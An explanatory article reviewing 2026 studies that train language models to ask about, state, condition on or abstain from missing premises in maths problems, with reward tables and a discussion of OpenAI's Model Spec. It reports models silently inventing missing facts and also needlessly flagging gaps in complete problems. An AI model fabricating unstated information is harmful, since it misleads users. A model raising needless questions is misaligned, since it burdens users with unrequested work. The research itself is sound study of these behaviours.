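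## Can training make models state, ask about or refuse a missing premise?

Ryu and colleagues' training helped models find premises that other people had left out. Two other studies from 2026 trained models on problems with a missing premise and rewarded them according to how they responded. The trained models invented missing information much less often. But neither study rewarded a model for stating a reasonable assumption and carrying on, which is often what a user wants.

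### Five responses to the same gap

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong and colleagues divide responses to incomplete problems into five kinds. The original version of one problem describes a ten-question contest in which a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she must have got 7 right. The altered version leaves out both point values. The sample answers below are invented, but the categories and numbers come from the study.

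| Response | Sample answer | Reward in training | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "Olivia got 7 right." | −1.0 | 0 |
| Explicit assumption | "Assuming a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, she got 7 right." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to tell." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b, she got (29 + 10b)/(a + b) right." | 0.6 | 75 |
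| Asking | "How many points does a correct answer earn, and how many does a wrong one lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |

The formula gives 7 if a is 5 and b is 2, and 9 if a is 4 and b is 7, so the answer depends on the missing numbers. The term "silent hallucination" covers remembered answers and mistakes as well as silent accommodation.

### Rewarding the response

Tong and colleagues made 120,000 incomplete maths problems for training. They had a language model map out the solution to an ordinary problem, showing which conditions each step used. The model then removed or blurred a condition that the answer depended on and rewrote the problem so that it read naturally. For testing, they used 274 problems from a separate pool, which three people had checked.

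They trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and becomes more likely to write ones like those that earned high rewards. They compared three reward schemes. The first used only complete problems and rewarded correct answers. The second added incomplete problems and rewarded the model for answering them with "I don't know". In the third, their new scheme, about 30% of the problems were incomplete, and a judge model sorted the responses to them into the five kinds.

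In the table, the missing-premise score is the average test score on the 274 problems. The other columns give the percentage of ordinary maths problems that each model solved.

| Model and reward | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69 | 75.20 | 37.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 |
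| Qwen3-8B, "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, five responses | 51.73 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 |
| Qwen3-14B, before reinforcement learning | 29.20 | 88.02 | 87.80 | 43.33 |
| Qwen3-14B, correct answers only | 5.29 | 94.84 | 93.60 | 69.17 |
| Qwen3-14B, "I don't know" | 49.43 | 89.72 | 91.20 | 67.28 |
| Qwen3-14B, five responses | 57.20 | 90.60 | 92.80 | 69.58 |

A silent hallucination scores 0 and every other response scores at least 25, so a low average means that most responses were silent hallucinations. After training on correct answers only, at least 65% of Qwen3-8B's responses and 79% of Qwen3-14B's must have been silent hallucinations.

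This is probably because every problem in that kind of training has an answer, so pointing out a gap never earns a reward, while a confident number often does. Under the new scheme, a confident number loses a point whenever the problem is incomplete. The models learned to abstain early in training, then gradually replaced some abstentions with conditional answers and questions. This order makes sense because "there isn't enough information" fits every incomplete problem, whereas to ask a good question, a model has to identify what is missing.

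The drop from 22.81 to 8.66 may exaggerate the harm that ordinary training does. The researchers had fine-tuned both Qwen models on their own synthetic data before measuring the starting scores, so training on correct answers may have partly undone the effect of that fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B, which didn't get this earlier fine-tuning, started at 3.28 and rose to 6.18 when trained on correct answers only.

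Training on correct answers doesn't seem to have removed the ability to spot gaps either. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same five-response scale from about 34 to about 9 on the first set and from about 21 to about 9 on the second. But when the researchers added a line inviting the model to reply "I don't know", it declined 74% of the first set and 52% of the second, slightly more than before the training (73% and 46%). The training seems to have changed what the model did by default more than what it could detect, which fits the gap between noticing and acting that Gu and colleagues found. These figures don't show how often the added line made the model decline solvable problems.

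### What the new reward costs

The new scheme made little difference on harder maths compared with training on correct answers only. On AIME 2024, where each model attempted 30 problems eight times, Qwen3-8B got one fewer of its 240 attempts right and Qwen3-14B got one more. The main loss of accuracy was on GSM8K's school-level word problems, where Qwen3-14B's error rate rose from 5.2% to 9.4%. The models may have started to treat complete problems as if they lacked a premise, but the paper doesn't report how many of the extra errors were refusals or questions.

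Training on a larger share of incomplete problems lowers GSM8K accuracy further. In a shorter training run, raising that share from 30% to 50% increased the missing-premise score from 43.8 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 90.1% to 82.1%. This loss is still smaller than the one Madiraju's labelling prompt caused in a small Gemma model.

The missing-premise scores need some caution because the same five categories determine both the reward and the test score. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent scoring. A model that always abstained would score exactly 50, close to Qwen3-8B's 51.73. An average can also hide how often a model silently invents something. Qwen3-14B could have scored about 57 by asking a question 57% of the time and silently inventing something the other 43%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model on at least 95% of the responses they checked,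 but those responses came from GPT-5 and a larger Qwen model, not from the models in the table.

The test problems also came from the same process as the training problems. Qwen3-8B scored only 15.41 when trained on the same amount of data made in the style of *TreeCut*, which removes conditions differently. It scored 47.35 when trained on data from another existing collection, nearly as high as with the researchers' own data. So training on one kind of gap may or may not help with others.

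### Giving the model what it asks for

In that study, a model that asked a question never got a reply. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided one. They took school maths problems, removed a sentence containing a number from each, and mixed these with an equal number of complete problems. The model had up to four turns. If it tried to solve an incomplete problem, a program replied that the answer was incorrect. If it answered "insufficient information", the program supplied the missing sentence so that the model could solve the problem.

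A model that points out the gap in an incomplete problem earns

reward = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × s

where n is the number of turns it used before pointing out the gap, and s is 1 if it then solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. This takes the two basic rewards, for detecting the gap and for solving the problem, to be 1 each. Stopping immediately and then solving the problem earns 1, while guessing once before stopping earns 0.85. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1 and a needless request for information costs 2.

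These numbers create an odd incentive. Guessing first costs only 0.15 if the problem is incomplete, but asking first costs 2 if it's complete. If p is the probability that something is missing, and a model can always ask after a failed guess, then asking first pays only when

0.15p > 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 93%. The trained models don't seem to have adopted this strategy, since they still found most gaps when the researchers allowed them fewer turns.

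The next table gives results on the incomplete GSM8K problems. Each cell shows the share of gaps the model detected, then the share of problems it eventually solved.

| Model | Untrained | Told that information may be missing | Trained on example dialogues | Trained interactively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% / 2% | 46% / 21% | 65% / 32% | 91% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% / 21% | 82% / 55% | 90% / 63% | 88% / 74% |
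| Qwen3-0.6B | 24% / 16% | 79% / 45% | 82% / 48% | 85% / 52% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% / 41% | 89% / 67% | 93% / 64% | 97% / 73% |

Interactive training made a large difference to Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the other three models, most of the improvement in detection came from a prompt warning that information might be missing. Interactive training helped them more with solving the problem once they had detected the gap, probably in part because it made them better at maths. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on complete GSM8K problems from 77.1% to 83.7%. After training, that model solved about 84% of the incomplete problems whose gaps it had detected, almost the same rate as for complete ones.

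Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method improves ordinary reasoning, but they compare their trained models with untrained ones. The five-response reward also improved ordinary maths by that standard, though it seemed to weaken ordinary reasoning under the different comparison made in its own study. To find out whether interactive training weakens ordinary reasoning, Qiu and colleagues would need to compare it with the same amount of training on complete problems alone.

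False alarms are infrequent but could still matter when few problems are incomplete. On a test in which half the problems were incomplete, the interactively trained Qwen2.5-1.5B detected 86% of the gaps, and 96% of its reports of a gap were correct, which implies it wrongly reported a gap in about 3.5% of the complete problems. At these rates, if only 50 of 1,000 problems were incomplete, it would flag about 43 correctly and 33 wrongly. Weak presupposition checkers also raised false alarms on ordinary questions.

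### Does the model know what to ask?

The two training signals teach different skills. Interactive training encourages a model to ask, because the reply helps it earn the larger part of the reward. But the program accepts just the words "insufficient information", which Tong and colleagues would class as abstention. The model doesn't have to specify what is missing, because the program already has that information.

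In one example, the task is to find the sum of the remainders when an integer is divided by 3 and by 5, with no information given about the integer. The trained model replies that it needs the integer's value. The program instead supplies the deleted information, that the integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15. The other two remainders must then be 1 and 2, so the answer is 3. A real user who knew only the remainder for 15 might have replied that they didn't know the integer, and neither the user nor the model would have realised that the user had the missing fact.

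Qiu and colleagues tested unhelpful replies such as "Don't ask me". After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped instead of inventing a value in 87% of these cases, up from 63%. Qwen2.5-3B did so in about 89% of cases both before and after training. When the useful reply was mixed with irrelevant chat, training raised the share of problems solved from 13% to 47% for the 1.5B model and from 51% to 70% for the 3B model.

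### When an assumption is the better answer

Both studies discourage models from answering "assuming a correct answer earns 5 points ...". The five-response reward penalises this answer, and the interactive program marks it wrong, just as if the model had assumed the 5 silently. This is reasonable for Olivia's contest, because many other scoring rules are possible, but the gaps in everyday questions can often be filled in an obvious way.

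OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes examples of when a model should state an assumption and when it should ask. In the October 2025 version, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction in case the user meant another Rochester. Asking which one the user means counts as a violation. But if the user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", and nothing in the conversation shows which team they mean, the model should ask, because several well-known teams share the name. It should also ask for the name of a pill when the label in a photo is blurred, rather than guess that it is ibuprofen.

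As these examples illustrate, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A trivial question "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". Users and developers can override these defaults, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

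The October version also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Stating an assumption is a form of hedging, so it ranks above giving no answer if the assumption is right and below it if the assumption is wrong. The five-response reward is −0.3 whether the assumption is right or wrong.

Tong and colleagues could have rewarded models for stating an assumption that matched the condition they had removed. With altered versions of published problems, though, this would partly reward models for remembering the originals. Everyday questions would be better training material, because a model could learn from them which assumptions are usually right.

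A stated assumption can also be hard to distinguish from a conditional answer. A model could answer the question about Dana with "yes, assuming the trip took less than an hour" or "if the trip took less than an hour, yes". These give the user the same information, but a judge model might score the first −0.3 and the second 0.6. The distinction matters more when the missing premise is a number. A user who is told "seven, assuming the usual scoring" has to redo the sum if the scoring was different, while the formula lets them put in the right values.

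OpenAI hides some models' reasoning chains and shows users at most a summary, so users may never see an assumption stated only in the chain. Tong and colleagues don't make clear whether their judge model read the chain or only the final response, so a trained model might have earned credit for stating an assumption that a user wouldn't see.

### Interruptions in long tasks

The case for asking gets stronger as the task gets longer. As a rough rule, a model should ask if

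c < p × L

where c is the cost of asking, p is the probability that the assumption is wrong, and L is the loss if it is. Suppose a model is about to write a financial report and is 90% sure that the figures are in euros. Answering a question would take the user two minutes. If the report takes three hours and a mistake would mean starting again, the expected loss from guessing is 18 minutes, so the model should ask. If the report takes one minute, the expected loss is six seconds, and the model should guess and state its assumption.

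Small risks also add up. If a long task rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. But stopping to check each one would frustrate users, and OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything automatically.

A model can avoid much of this by listing its assumptions at the start. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model sets out its plan, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned. The user can correct all of it in a single reply. This works only for assumptions the model has identified, so a model that doesn't account for travel time between two meetings won't list an assumption about it.

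Some gaps appear only once the work is under way, when the user may be asleep or in a meeting. Stopping to ask could then delay the work by hours instead of two minutes. OpenAI suggests asking while continuing with preliminary steps where possible. The model could gather the figures for the financial report and leave the currency conversion until the user replies. For actions that are hard to undo, OpenAI recommends a safer version, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. If the model finishes before the user returns, it should state the assumption at the top of the report so the user sees it before relying on the figures.

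Neither training method prepares a model for these trade-offs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the number of turns and the length of responses, not the burden on real users. Their penalty for a needless question is the same for every problem, so it discourages questions equally, whatever is at stake. By the rule above, a two-minute question is never worth asking before a one-minute report that is easy to redo, but it is worth asking before a three-hour report if the assumption has more than about a 1% chance of being wrong.
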